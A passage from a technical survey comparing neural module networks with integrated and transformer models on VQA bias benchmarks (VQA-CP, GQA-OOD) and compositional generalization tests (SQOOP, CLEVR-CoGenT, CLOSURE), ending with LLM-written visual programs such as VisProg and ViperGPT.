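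Agrawal and colleagues then replaced individual parts with more conventional ones and measured the effect on VQA-CP v1:

| Version of GVQA | Yes/no | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.7% | 24.9% | 39.2% |
| Concept recognizer also receives the question's first words | 51.6% | 24.4% | 33.6% |
| LSTM replaces the rule that extracts the concept to check | 36.0% | 24.9% | 27.3% |
| LSTM replaces the part that determines the type of answer | 64.7% | 25.3% | 39.4% |

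Accuracy on yes/no questions fell to about the level of SAN and the NMN when an LSTM that read the whole question replaced a rule that picked out one word. An LSTM that only helped to determine the type of answer did not lower accuracy. The effect therefore depends on whether the component that reads the whole question can influence the choice between possible answers, as it can in the 2015 NMN.

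The changes affected almost only yes/no questions, which Teney and colleagues advise against using. On other questions in VQA-CP v2, GVQA scored 22.1%, below the NMN's 25.7%, even though its designers built it for this test. Resistance to priors also reduced accuracy on ordinary data. On VQA v2, GVQA scored 48.2% and SAN scored 52.0%.

### Other routes for bias

Removing the LSTM would not make an NMN free of answer priors, because they can also enter through the answer module, the features and the generator.

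The answer module is the last step of a program. A typical final layer computes

p = softmax(Wx + b)

where x holds the features of the attended region and W and b are learned. If the features do not help to tell the answers apart, the best the layer can do is ignore them and set b so that p matches the answer frequencies in training. With 70% "white", 20% "black" and 10% "brown", it would output those three probabilities for every picture. In practice the features help somewhat, and b decides the cases in which they are unclear.

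The module classify[color] trains only on questions about color, so it learns the answer frequencies of those questions. VQA-CP changes these frequencies between training and test. The argument that a module has little information from which to guess an answer is therefore weak for this kind of bias, because the module's name identifies the type of question. The argument is stronger for biases that depend on the question's other words, since classify[color] does not receive a word such as "dog" unless something else passes it on.

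To measure how much those other words matter, Peng and colleagues trained models on whole questions and then tested them with only the opening words, such as "what color is", or only the remainder, such as "the flower". On VQA-CP v2, LXMERT scored 21.1% with the opening, 36.8% with the remainder and 41.0% with the whole question. The researchers conclude that the words after the opening contribute more to language bias than the question type does. If they are right, keeping the name of the object away from the answer module is an advantage. But a correct answer from the remainder doesn't prove that the model used a bias, because someone who sees a picture and the words "a cowboy hat?" can guess the question and check for the hat.

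In many modular systems, the question's words reach the modules. Feng's lecture slides, *Neural Module Networks*, describe how the design changed between the 2016 version of the first NMN and its 2017 successor. The 2016 version adds the LSTM's output to the last module's output and passes the sum through another layer, so the two are mixed before the system produces an answer. In the 2017 system by Hu and colleagues, attention chooses each module's words, so a module that should only name a color may also receive some information from the word "banana" and learn that bananas are yellow. This problem is worse for modules that run on LXMERT's question-aware box vectors.

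Even pure image features can carry this bias. An answer module may have learned to output "yellow" whenever the features show a banana, even a green one. Irrelevant objects elsewhere in the image can also influence the answer. Peng and colleagues cite SwapMix, a 2022 study that swapped such objects and found that VQA models relied on them too heavily.

The program generator can contribute to this reliance only if training on answers shapes it. The 2015 parser followed fixed rules, so it could not learn which programs tend to be rewarded, but a generator trained with REINFORCE can. If most "is there a" questions in training have the answer "no", a program that looks for the wrong object will often find nothing, answer "no" and earn a reward, so the generator might keep using it. This risk follows from how the reward works, but it is hypothetical here because neither VQA-CP nor GQA-OOD measures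 it. Language models that write programs have their own biases, and an executor with exact rules can still receive concepts that the perception component has learned wrongly.

A modular system has one practical advantage: a researcher can test these routes one at a time. For example, feeding classify[color] an empty attention map would show which color it predicts without visual evidence. An integrated model has no equivalent part to isolate.

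### Rare answers in GQA-OOD

In *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) instead left GQA's training set unchanged, with its natural tendencies, and separated common from rare answers in the validation and test questions. They built this benchmark, GQA-OOD, in three steps.

"Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... But Should VQA Expect Them To?" groups questions by both type and subject, which separates questions about the color of roses from questions about the color of violets. "Red" is then a common answer for roses and a rare one for violets. VQA-CP cannot make this distinction because it groups questions by their opening words.

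They then measured how uneven the answers in each group are, using the normalized entropy

ē = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ / log d

where pᵢ is the share of answer i and d is the number of different answers. It equals 1 if all answers are equally common. They kept only groups below 0.9.

Finally, they counted an answer as rare if it occurred at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group. In an invented group of 20 questions about roses, the answer is red for 12, white for 5, yellow for 2 and blue for 1. The normalized entropy is 0.75, so the group qualifies. The average answer occurs five times, so the limit is six. White, yellow and blue are therefore rare, and red is common.

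Kervadec and colleagues compared systems on a test set with 1,733 questions that have common answers and 1,063 that have rare ones. The comparison includes one system with neural modules, the Meta Module Network, which they describe as a hybrid of an NMN and an integrated model. BAN and MCAN are integrated models that use attention. The last column gives the difference between a system's scores on common and rare answers as a percentage of its score on rare answers.

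| System | Common answers | Rare answers | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, question only | 34.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| Anderson and colleagues' attention model | 49.1% | 42.1% | 16.6% |
| BAN | 51.9% | 47.2% | 9.9% |
| MCAN | 53.4% | 46.5% | 14.8% |
| Meta Module Network | 55.5% | 48.0% | 15.6% |
| LXMERT | 57.7% | 49.8% | 15.9% |

The modular Meta Module Network seems to depend on answer frequencies about as much as LXMERT does. Both score 59.6% on GQA as a whole, and their relative gaps in accuracy between common and infrequent answers are almost equal. Kervadec and colleagues conclude that the Meta Module Network struggles more with infrequent answers. This conclusion is doubtful, because the network trails LXMERT by 1.8 points on infrequent answers, which is only about 19 questions, and by 2.2 points on common ones. BAN, which has no modules, has the smallest relative gap.

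The accuracy of the visual input seems to matter more than architecture. Kervadec and colleagues trained a transformer that received the true objects from GQA's annotations instead of a detector's output. Its accuracy on the validation questions hardly changed as the answers became rarer. The other models' accuracy fell steeply, and on the rarest answers was about 30 points below their overall accuracy. The transformer had no program and no modules, so a system does not need them to avoid this shortcut if its visual input is accurate enough, while poor input makes guessing more useful.

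Some of the benefit also carries over to ordinary vision. In a follow-up, Kervadec and colleagues initialized LXMERT with this transformer's weights, which raised LXMERT's accuracy on rare answers. Better training can therefore improve an integrated model without changing its architecture.

The choice of training questions also had a large effect on accuracy for the rarest answers. Anderson and colleagues' model scored 24.6% on these when trained on GQA's balanced questions and 18.3% when trained on the full, unbalanced set. Its overall accuracy barely differed, at 60.7% and 59.8%. Aissa and colleagues trained NMNs on the unbalanced questions in their curriculum experiments, so some of the accuracy they report may come from reliance on answer frequencies.

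Results on GQA-OOD also support the criticism of VQA-CP. Kervadec and colleagues tested three methods that other researchers had developed to reduce bias on VQA-CP, and all three lowered the score of Anderson and colleagues' model on rare answers, from 42.1% to between 30.8% and 35.7%. One of these methods had raised the model's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 40.1% to 52.0%. The methods did weaken the models' preference for common answers, but mostly by reducing accuracy on common answers.

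Software wrote GQA-OOD's questions from templates, so the benchmark can't measure how a system handles rare answers to questions that people ask. GQA's answers also cover only about 70% of those in VQA v2.

### Transformers and later models

Large pretrained transformers did not solve the problem. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues, 2022) tested two of them, ViLBERT and ALBEF, on VQA v2 and VQA-CP. It included two versions of ALBEF, one that chooses from a fixed list of answers and one that writes its answer word by word.

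| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT, better of two versions | 67.0% | 42.9% | 24.1 | 64% |
| ALBEF, fixed list, pretrained on 14 million images | 70.3% | 45.2% | 25.1 | 64% |
| ALBEF, written answers, no image-text pretraining | 61.4% | 36.6% | 24.8 | 60% |
| ALBEF, written answers, pretrained on 14 million images | 72.1% | 49.6% | 22.5 | 69% |

The loss ranged from 21.8 to 25.6 points across all the versions tested. The 2015 NMN lost 24.2 points on VQA-CP v2. The transformers lost about as many points as the NMN, which had far weaker vision and no pretraining, but they kept a larger share of their score because they started higher. Pretraining reduced the loss when ALBEF generated its answers and slightly increased it when ALBEF chose them from a list.

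CF-VQA, a model that explicitly corrects for language bias but uses neither a transformer nor pretraining, lost only about 10 points. According to the 2022 study, this suggests that addressing the specific problem helps more than scale. Teney and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because a method aimed at VQA-CP may be exploiting the way the test was made.

The same study also trained models on one dataset and tested them on another, without arranging the answer frequencies in advance. The models again relied on answer priors. After training on VQA v2, ViLBERT answered "2" to many counting questions whose correct answer was "1". After training on Visual Genome, another dataset of questions about photographs, it sometimes answered "helmet" when asked what a skateboarder was wearing for protection, even though the skateboarder had no helmet on.

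Some models had also learned the wording of the questions. Questions about dogs and cats in GQA usually contain the word "animal", while those in Visual Genome may ask who is holding the Frisbee. After training on GQA, ViLBERT scored 47 points lower on Visual Genome than on GQA for questions with the answer "dog". This problem would affect an NMN mainly through its generator, which has to recognize that both wordings call for the same program.

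Peng and colleagues found that a simple rewording of the training questions can reduce the dependence on question types. They moved the opening words of each training question to the end, so that "what color is the flower?" became "the flower what color is?", and tested on normal questions. LXMERT's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 rose from 43.3% to 53.7%, while its accuracy on VQA v2 fell by only 0.3 points. Most of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 46.4% to 75.2%. Accuracy rose by only 1.9 points on questions whose answer was neither yes, no nor a number, but reversed frequencies are unlikely to explain that improvement.

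VQA-CP is largely no longer meaningful as an out-of-distribution test for the vision-language models of 2025 and 2026, because it works only if a model's training data have the answer frequencies that the test's designers chose. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) note in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* that tests such as VQA-CP were designed to detect shortcuts, not leakage from pretraining on web data. VQA-CP consists of public questions from older datasets, so a current model may have seen both the training and test questions. A high score could then reflect memorization, and a low score could have causes other than the answer frequencies in the training data.

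Current models can still take shortcuts, as the CodeV study showed when models answered correctly after irrelevant crops. To detect such guessing without knowing the training data, Teney and colleagues recommend altering the image or the question so that the correct answer changes, then testing the model on both versions. If the model answers "red" for both a photograph of a red rose and a copy with the rose colored blue, it has not used the color in the picture. The altered image has to be new, so that the model cannot have seen it in training.

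## Answering new combinations of familiar concepts

A system can rely on a shortcut even if it doesn't depend on answer frequencies. Suppose that in the training pictures all cubes are gray or blue, all cylinders are red or green, and there are as many cubes as cylinders, so neither shape is the more common answer. A system can still name the shape correctly by checking only the color. Such a system has memorized which concepts occur together, and it will call a red cube a cylinder. Tests such as VQA-CP may not detect this, because they only change how often each answer occurs.

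Systematic generalization means correctly handling new combinations of concepts that each appeared in training. A modular design seems well suited to it, since a program can join the module for "red" to the module for "cube" even if no training example combined them. In experiments, NMNs have clearly outperformed integrated models when the new combination was in the question and the system had the correct program, but they did little better, and sometimes worse, when it was in the picture.

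### Longer questions in SHAPES

Andreas and colleagues included an early test of new combinations in their 2015 paper, using the SHAPES dataset. It has 244 questions and 15,616 images, and each question combines two to four attributes, shapes or relations. They trained one neural module network (NMN) on all the training questions and another on all but the longest, whose programs have six modules. Their baseline combined image features with an LSTM.

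| Questions | Always the more common answer | Integrated baseline | NMN | NMN, no six-module questions in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 modules | 64.4% | 71.9% | 89.7% | 97.7% |
| 5 modules | 62.5% | 62.5% | 92.4% | 91.1% |
| 6 modules | 61.7% | 61.7% | 85.2% | 89.7% |
| All | 63.0% | 65.3% | 90.6% | 90.8% |

On questions with five or six modules, the baseline did no better than always giving the same answer. The second NMN scored 89.7% on six-module questions although it was not trained on any, so its modules still worked in programs longer than those they were trained in.

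The NMN used fixed rules to turn each question into a program. These rules work the same way for long and short questions, so only the modules had to generalize. Johnson and colleagues instead used a generator that learned from examples, and after training on short CLEVR questions, their system did worse than the baseline on long ones. The generator caused much of this failure. When they trained it further on questions of all lengths, without gold programs for the long ones, and left the modules unchanged, accuracy on long questions rose from 55.3% to 77.8%. A baseline trained on the same questions reached 67.8%.

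### Unseen pairs in SQOOP

SHAPES tests longer questions, but it does not control which concepts appear together. In 2018 Bahdanau and colleagues built SQOOP (Spatial Queries On Object Pairs) to control this. They reasoned that a person who knows what violins and cars are can check whether there is a violin under the car, however unusual the question is.

Each SQOOP picture shows five letters or digits in random positions. A question names two of them and a relation, as in "Is there an A left of a B?" There are 36 characters and four relations, and a question never names the same character twice, which gives 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions. Both characters are always in the picture, so a system cannot answer by checking whether they are present. To make questions with the answer "no" harder, the picture also has some other character to the right of the A and another to the left of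 the B.

The researchers varied how many partners each first character has in the training questions. With one partner, a first character "A" might always be paired with "B", and training covers 144 questions, leaving the other 4,896 for the test. With 18 partners, training covers about half of all questions. Every training set has about a million examples, so the one-partner version has less variety but no less data, with roughly 7,000 pictures per question.

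In the one-partner version, a network can learn the shortcut of looking for a B whenever the question starts with "A", without using the second character. A network that does this will still look for a B when the question is about an A and a C.

All the NMNs in the main comparison had three modules, one for each word of the question, but they connected them in different ways:

- Tree: relation(first(image), second(image))
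- Chain: relation(second(first(image)))
- Chain with shortcuts: the same as the chain, except that every module also receives the image

Bahdanau and colleagues compared neural module networks with MAC and with FiLM, an integrated network in which the question rescales and shifts the image features. The table gives the errors on unseen pairs after training with one partner.

| System | Error |
|---|---|
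| Tree NMN | close to 0 |
| MAC | 13.67% ± 9.97 |
| FiLM | 34.73% ± 4.61 |
| Chain NMN with shortcuts | similar to MAC and FiLM |
| Chain NMN | close to guessing (50%) |

The tree worked with both Residual and Find modules, which differ in whether modules share weights. MAC and FiLM had error rates below 1% when training covered every pair, so they could do the task itself. In 3 of 15 runs, MAC also solved the one-partner version, with an error rate of about 0.5%. In those runs, one of its steps attended mostly to the first character and another to the second. An integrated network can therefore find the general solution, but its design doesn't make this likely.

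The chain NMN has the same modules as the tree NMN and receives the same words. It learned the task easily when training covered every pair, but it did worse than the integrated networks on unseen pairs and still generalized poorly with 18 partners. Five chain networks trained on the one-partner version hardly agreed with one another on the test questions, so their answers were close to random.

A likely reason is that the tree's second module receives only the image and the word "B", so it has to learn to find a B. In the chain, the second module works on the output of the first and can adapt to whatever the "A" module produces. This works in training, where "A" always comes first, but fails when another letter replaces it. Even in a modular network, the connections therefore have to keep apart the things that should vary independently.

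### When training chooses the structure

In the tree NMN, people had chosen the layout. Bahdanau and colleagues next tested whether training would find it. Their system ran both the tree and the chain and averaged the answers:

p(yes) = p(tree) × p(yes | tree) + p(chain) × p(yes | chain)

Training adjusted p(tree) together with the modules. The researchers started it at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and trained five networks from each starting value. The table shows the results with one partner.

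| Modules | Initial p(tree) | Final p(tree) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.89% |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.64% |
| Residual | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.16% |
| Find | 0.1 | 0.00 | 47.54% |
| Find | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.78% |
| Find | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.41% |

Training never reached the tree layout from a starting value of 0.1. Both layouts can fit the training questions, so the answers provide little signal for switching. Bahdanau and colleagues add that 0.1 is already high, because a harder dataset has far more than two possible layouts.

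In the second row, the error is low even though the system never settled on a layout. The formula can explain this. Suppose the right answer is "no", and the tree gives "no" a probability of 1 while the chain gives "yes" a probability of 1. With p(tree) at 0.56, the overall probability of "yes" is only 0.44, so the system answers "no". When the tree gives its answer a probability of 1, it determines the system's answer whenever p(tree) is above 0.5.

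Another experiment kept the tree fixed and used training to determine which words each module received. As in Hu and colleagues' 2017 system, each module received an attention-weighted mixture of the question's words.

| Partners in training | Tree NMN with learned attention | MAC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.19% ± 16.02 | 13.67% ± 9.97 |
| 2 | 2.82% ± 8.18 | 9.21% ± 4.31 |
| 18 | 0.16% ± 0.12 | 0.53% ± 0.74 |

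When each character has only one partner in the training questions, the first character identifies the second, so a module that should read "B" can succeed in training by reading "A". The networks that generalized well were those in which each of the two modules focused on a different character. Adding a second partner was enough to make nine out of ten runs almost perfect, while only one MAC run in ten got below 1% error. A suitable layout therefore let the system generalize from less varied training questions, even when it had to learn everything else.

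In the original SQOOP pictures, any character can appear next to any other. D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix changed this in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* by showing only two characters per picture, so that in training each character appeared with just one other. The table gives accuracy on unseen pairs.

| System | Five characters per picture | Two characters per picture |
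|---|---|---|
| Tree NMN, Residual modules | 99.96% | 88.5% |
| Tree NMN, Find modules | 99.8% | 84% |
| FiLM | 70% | 77% |
| MAC | 84% | 66% |

The NMNs still scored higher, but the better one's lead over the best integrated network shrank from about 16 points to about 12. The correct tree sends the word "A" to the right module, but it cannot ensure that the module learns to detect an A if every training picture with an A also contains a B.

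### New colors for familiar shapes

In CLEVR-CoGenT, the new combinations appear in the pictures. Cubes and cylinders swap their sets of colors between training and test, so no training picture contains a red cube, for example.

Johnson and colleagues trained their system with 18,000 gold programs and let it write its own programs in the test.

| System | Training colors | Swapped colors |
|---|---|---|
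| LSTM, question only | 55.2% | 50.9% |
| Attention baseline | 80.3% | 68.7% |
| Johnson and colleagues' NMN | 96.6% | 73.7% |

The NMN remained the most accurate, but it lost 22.9 points while the baseline lost 11.6. On questions about an object's shape or color, it was no better than the baseline. Johnson and colleagues found this unsurprising, because a system that never sees a red cube doesn't need to learn that "red" refers to a color and not a shape.

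The NMN did adapt faster. After further training without gold programs on 30,000 questions about 3,000 pictures with the swapped colors, it scored 92.7% on the swapped colors, against 75.8% for the baseline. Its accuracy on the original colors fell to 76.1%, probably because this training did not include them.

D'Amario and colleagues asked whether dividing the network into modules differently would help. In most NMNs, all the modules share one image encoder, the layers that prepare the image features for them. If that encoder mixes color with shape, every module receives features that mix the two. They compared using one encoder for all tasks, one for each group of related tasks (such as those about color), and one for each task.

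The first experiments used pictures of handwritten digits that varied in color, brightness and size, with 450 possible combinations. Using a separate encoder for each group of tasks worked best, in some cases by about 15 points. Training on ten times as many examples of the same combinations did not improve accuracy on new ones.

They then gave Vector-NMN, the design whose modules output a single vector, eight encoders for CLEVR-CoGenT. The system received gold programs.

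| Questions | One encoder | Eight encoders |
|---|---|---|
| All, training colors | 98.0% | 94.4% |
| All, swapped colors | 73.2% | 77.3% |
| What shape is it? (swapped) | 40% | 52% |
| What color is it? (swapped) | 60% | 67% |
| Do two objects have the same shape? (swapped) | 89% | 79% |

Accuracy rose on questions about an object's shape or color, which the swapped colors affect most, but the largest gain was 13 points, on questions about whether two objects are the same size. With the training colors, the change lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. CLEVR has only three shapes, so guessing gets about a third of the shape questions right, and 40% is not much better. MAC and FiLM both scored 36% on these questions, but MAC, which has no modules or program, reached 68% on color questions. D'Amario and colleagues do not know how separate encoders produce the improvement.

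### New combinations of steps

CLOSURE asks new questions about images drawn from the same distribution as CLEVR's. Bahdanau and colleagues noticed that CLEVR uses phrases such as "the same size as the brown cube" only in certain positions, and never in questions that compare two objects. CLOSURE adds such phrases to comparison questions. For example, one question asks whether a rubber object that is the same size as the gray cylinder is also the same color as a small shiny block. CLOSURE has seven tests of this kind, each with 3,600 questions, and the models train only on CLEVR.

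The table shows which construction each test combines with a "same as" phrase. "Own" means the system wrote its own programs, and "gold" means it received the correct ones. The last row is the simple average of the seven scores.

| Construction | MAC | NS-VQA, own | Johnson and colleagues' modules, own | Johnson and colleagues' modules, gold | Vector-NMN, own | Vector-NMN, gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
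| Spatial phrase inside it | 99.0% | 98.3% | 95.6% | 98.1% | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| Spatial phrase around it | 76.8% | 97.3% | 79.8% | 79.3% | 97.3% | 98.7% |
| Comparison | 65.3% | 96.1% | 89.2% | 90.7% | 95.3% | 98.5% |
| Comparison and spatial phrase | 66.2% | 95.4% | 89.8% | 91.2% | 94.4% | 98.4% |
| "Or" | 75.2% | 69.5% | 34.1% | 44.8% | 64.9% | 91.5% |
| "Or" and spatial phrase | 70.4% | 50.4% | 25.5% | 47.9% | 47.4% | 88.6% |
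| "And" and spatial phrase | 63.7% | 33.3% | 37.6% | 64.9% | 32.5% | 86.3% |
| Average | 73.8% | 77.2% | 64.5% | 73.8% | 75.6% | 94.4% |

NS-VQA has an exact executor, so its 33.3% accuracy on the "and" questions is probably due to wrong programs. Its program generator was trained on all 700,000 gold programs in CLEVR but still could not reliably produce "and" programs with a "same as" step. The results also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of up to 28 points for NS-VQA on the "or" questions.

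Even with gold programs, Johnson and colleagues' modules averaged only 73.8%, the same as MAC, so wrong programs are not the only problem. NMNs are supposed to let people rearrange modules freely, and the same type of module had generalized perfectly in the SQOOP tree. Bahdanau and colleagues could not explain the difference. Vector-NMN did much better with gold programs, but with its own programs it averaged less than two points more than MAC.

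D'Amario and colleagues also tested their eight encoders on CLOSURE, where the encoders lowered Vector-NMN's accuracy on all seven tests. With gold programs in both cases, the average fell from 94.4% to 80.6%. The encoders therefore helped with new combinations of color and shape but hurt with new combinations of steps. One explanation they suggest is that having more modules allows a greater variety of networks, so a network assembled for an unfamiliar program may differ more from those used in training.

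A few examples can restore much of the lost accuracy. Bahdanau and colleagues trained the models further on CLEVR plus 36 questions for each CLOSURE test. When these questions came with gold programs, NS-VQA scored 100% on all seven tests. Without gold programs, it had to find the programs through REINFORCE. It found them for six tests and scored at least 99.5% on each, but it reached only 51.2% on the "and" questions because its generator gave the right programs such a low probability that it never sampled them. MAC, which needs no programs, improved to 93.0% on the "and" questions but stayed near 81% on simple comparisons.

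### Modules built from transformers

The modular systems in these tests used convolutional modules. Yamada, D'Amario and colleagues replaced them with transformer layers in *Transformer Module Networks for Systematic Generalization in Visual Question Answering* (2022; journal version 2024).

In a transformer module network (TMN), each module is a stack of one or two transformer layers. Each module receives a set of vectors for the image, another vector that collects information for the answer, and an argument, such as "red". It updates the vectors and passes them to the next module. With one layer per module, an 18-step program produces an 18-layer network. The modules can run in a single sequence (a stack) or in two branches that a later module joins (a tree).

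The comparison includes two ordinary 12-layer transformers, one given the question and the other given the gold program as a sequence of tokens instead. All the systems score between 97% and 98% on ordinary CLEVR questions.

| System | Gold program | CLEVR-CoGenT, swapped colors | CLOSURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | no | 78.9% | 57.4% |
| Transformer with program | yes | 81.7% | 64.5% |
| Vector-NMN | yes | 73.2% | 94.4% |
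| TMN, stack | yes | 80.6% | 90.9% |
| TMN, tree | yes | 80.1% | 95.4% |

The tree TMN beat the ordinary transformer by 38 points on new combinations of steps. Modules made almost no difference on new combinations of color and shape, where the ordinary transformer outperformed Vector-NMN. Yamada and colleagues expected this, because the transformers and the TMNs use the same visual features, and D'Amario and colleagues had found that the image encoder matters most for new visual combinations.

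Better visual features improved both models. When Yamada and colleagues used features from a detector trained on Visual Genome's photographs, accuracy on the swapped colors rose from 78.9% to 87.5% for the ordinary transformer and from 80.1% to 86.4% for the tree TMN. On CLOSURE, the same change added 4.7 points for the transformer and 1.0 for the TMN. A comparison on CLEVR-CoGenT therefore means little unless the systems had the same pretraining.

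To find out what made the TMN generalize, the researchers changed which steps share a module.

| Modules in the stack TMN | CLOSURE |
|---|---|
| 26, one for each kind of step | 90.9% |
| 12, each for a group of similar steps | 93.7% |
| 12, each for a random group of steps | 93.0% |
| 12, assigned by position in the program | 68.4% |

In the last version, the first step always uses the first module, whatever the step is, so no module can specialize. Accuracy dropped by more than 20 points. But random groups of steps worked about as well as sensible ones. A module has to handle the same steps every time, but those steps need not have anything in common. A module for a random group has no meaningful name, so good generalization does not require modules that a person can interpret.

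Yamada and colleagues also made GQA-SGL, a photograph-based test whose questions combine existing GQA programs in new ways. The second column shows accuracy on ordinary GQA questions of the same four types.

| System | GQA, same types | GQA-SGL |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 67.6% | 47.7% ± 2.1 |
| Transformer with program | 67.0% | 52.2% ± 3.2 |
| Meta Module Network | 67.8% | 51.0% ± 1.5 |
| TMN, tree | 65.2% | 53.7% ± 1.7 |

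The tree TMN lost the least accuracy, but its lead over the transformer with the program was smaller than the variation between training runs. Yamada and colleagues suggest that modules matter less on GQA because its questions are simpler, with programs of at most 9 steps compared with up to 26 in CLOSURE.

### How much the correct program contributes

Most of the high scores for NMNs in these tests depend on a program that the system did not generate. People chose the tree for SQOOP, and Vector-NMN and the TMNs received gold programs. The integrated models usually received only the question. D'Amario and colleagues acknowledge that this difference rules out a direct comparison.

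Giving the transformer the program raised its accuracy on CLOSURE by 7.1 points, but the tree TMN scored another 30.9 points higher with the same information. Most of the TMN's advantage over the transformer without the program therefore comes from how it uses the program rather than from the information the program contains.

In practice, however, a system must first generate the program from the question. When Vector-NMN did this, its average accuracy on CLOSURE fell from 94.4% to 75.6%, which removed nearly all of its lead over MAC. The program generator was a small network trained only on CLEVR questions, and a better one could recover some of the loss. Kamata, Yamada and Okatani (2023), in *Self-Modularized Transformer*, also point out that NMNs rely heavily on human-designed sub-tasks and layouts, which most datasets do not supply.

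### Results from 2025 and 2026

As with VQA-CP, these tests are less informative for large vision-language models, whose training data are unknown and probably include web images of red cubes. But *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) argues that attributes such as color, shape and texture can combine in so many ways that most combinations remain rare in a dataset of any size. *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025) tested whether models could match colors and relations to objects in unseen combinations, and found that all of them had trouble with relations. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj report in their 2025 survey that later work using more program supervision, targeted extra data or training that separates the attributes reduced the failures on CLEVR-CoGenT but did not eliminate them.

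Camposampiero and Barbiero (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 vision models to measure how well they recognize new combinations. Their design, Attribute Invariant Networks, improved accuracy by 23.43% over the baselines and increased the number of parameters by 16%, compared with 600% for designs that separate the attributes completely. These models do not answer questions, but the result fits D'Amario and colleagues' finding that some separation in the visual part of a system helps.

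In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) trained their own question-answering models instead of testing a finished one. They trained small transformers on top of pretrained image encoders, using rendered pictures in which they controlled every combination. One of their three sets of pictures has 192 kinds of object, each with its own combination of shape, size and material. They reserved 20% of these kinds for the test and used 80%, 40% or 20% for training, always with 40,000 pictures.

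They also compared two ways of describing a picture. The encoder DINOv2 produces 256 vectors, one for each small patch. The object-centric version compresses them into seven vectors, and training encourages each to represent one object or the background. The table gives accuracy on the reserved objects.

| Image description | Transformer | 80% of objects in training | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
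| Patches | 2 layers | 69.5% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Objects | 2 layers | 76.5% | 71.1% | 55.6% |
| Patches | 5 layers | 85.4% | 70.3% | 55.4% |
| Objects | 5 layers | 82.5% | 73.3% | 55.5% |

Object vectors helped the smaller transformer in every case. The larger one did better with patches when the training pictures were varied, and equally well with either input when they were not. None of the systems came close to solving the hardest version. Accuracy on familiar objects rose as the training pictures became less varied, because there were fewer combinations to learn, so the systems would have appeared to be improving on an ordinary test.

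The variety of the training pictures mattered more than their number. Nearly all the models did at least as well when trained on about 16,000 pictures from the most varied set as when trained on 40,000 from the middle one.

Kapl and colleagues also trained a transformer on the true properties of every object, which ruled out perceptual errors. It answered almost every question about familiar objects correctly, and almost every question about new ones after the most varied training. After the least varied training, it barely reached 80% on new objects. Even with correct labels, the transformer depended on which properties had occurred together in training, so better vision alone would not have been enough. XNM, which has four simple modules, scored 100% on the swapped colors of CLEVR-CoGenT when it received true labels and gold programs. That contrast favors modules with narrow functions,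 but the two tests used different pictures and held out different combinations, and Kapl and colleagues' transformer had no program to follow.

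## Programs written by language models and run on pretrained vision models

Two research groups built modular systems without training any part of them, by having a large language model write the program and using existing vision models as the modules. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg, and *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) introduced a system of the same name. Such systems need few or no gold programs and can look for objects that nobody listed in advance. However, later tests showed that their programs often did not match the question's meaning, and that much of ViperGPT's accuracy came from a module that can answer whole questions by itself.

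### From a question to Python code

VisProg gives the language model GPT-3 a prompt with about 20 questions from GQA, each followed by a program that a person wrote, and then the new question. GPT-3 continues the pattern and writes the missing program without receiving the image. Gupta and Kembhavi wrote 31 example programs for GQA. One of them answers "What color is the curtain that is to the right of the mirror?" in three steps:

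1. "Loc" has an object detector find the mirror.
2. "CropRight" keeps only the part of the picture to the right of the mirror.
3. "Vqa" passes that part to ViLT, an integrated VQA model, with the simpler question "What color is the curtain?"

ViperGPT gives the language model Codex a description of an application programming interface (API), the set of functions a program may call. The description covers each function's purpose, inputs and outputs, with short examples, but not its implementation. Codex then writes ordinary Python, including loops, sorting and arithmetic. The function "find" calls an object detector, "verify_property" checks a property with a model that compares images with text, "simple_query" sends a question to the integrated model BLIP-2, and "llm_query" queries GPT-3 for outside knowledge.

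In one of Surís and colleagues' examples, the picture shows two children and some muffins, and the question is "How many muffins can each kid have for it to be fair?" These are the main steps of the program and the values they returned:

| Code | Returned value |
|---|---|
| `muffin_patches = image_patch.find("muffin")` | 8 image crops, one for each muffin |
| `kid_patches = image_patch.find("kid")` | 2 image crops, one for each child |
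| `len(muffin_patches) // len(kid_patches)` | 8 // 2 = 4 |

Codex interpreted "fair" as an equal split, and Python did the division, so no network had to learn arithmetic. A reader can check both counts against the picture. The answer alone would not reveal every mistake, because Python's "//" division operator rounds down. If the detector had mistaken a cookie for a ninth muffin, the answer would still have been 4, whereas drawing two boxes around one child would have changed it to 2.

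VisProg scored 50.5% on a sample of GQA questions, compared with 47.8% for ViLT alone. VisProg's score came from a majority vote among five runs with different example programs. A single run scored 48.2% with randomly chosen examples and 50.0% with hand-picked ones. ViperGPT scored 48.1% on GQA, compared with 44.7% for BLIP-2. VisProg and ViperGPT both scored well below LXMERT's 60%, but LXMERT was trained on GQA questions.

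### What pretrained modules solve

Earlier program generators needed hundreds or thousands of gold programs, or had to learn from rewards. GPT-3 and Codex had already learned to write code from other text, so they needed only a few examples. Adding a module takes little more than describing it in the prompt.

An NMN's "find" module trained on answers alone could learn to return only black dogs when it should return all dogs. Training a detector on labeled boxes does not reward this error, and the detector receives only the word "dog", not the rest of the question. Python's "len" function only counts the items it is given, so it cannot take over the detector's work. These detectors also accept any short noun phrase, whereas a system such as NS-VQA can recognize only the concepts its designers listed.

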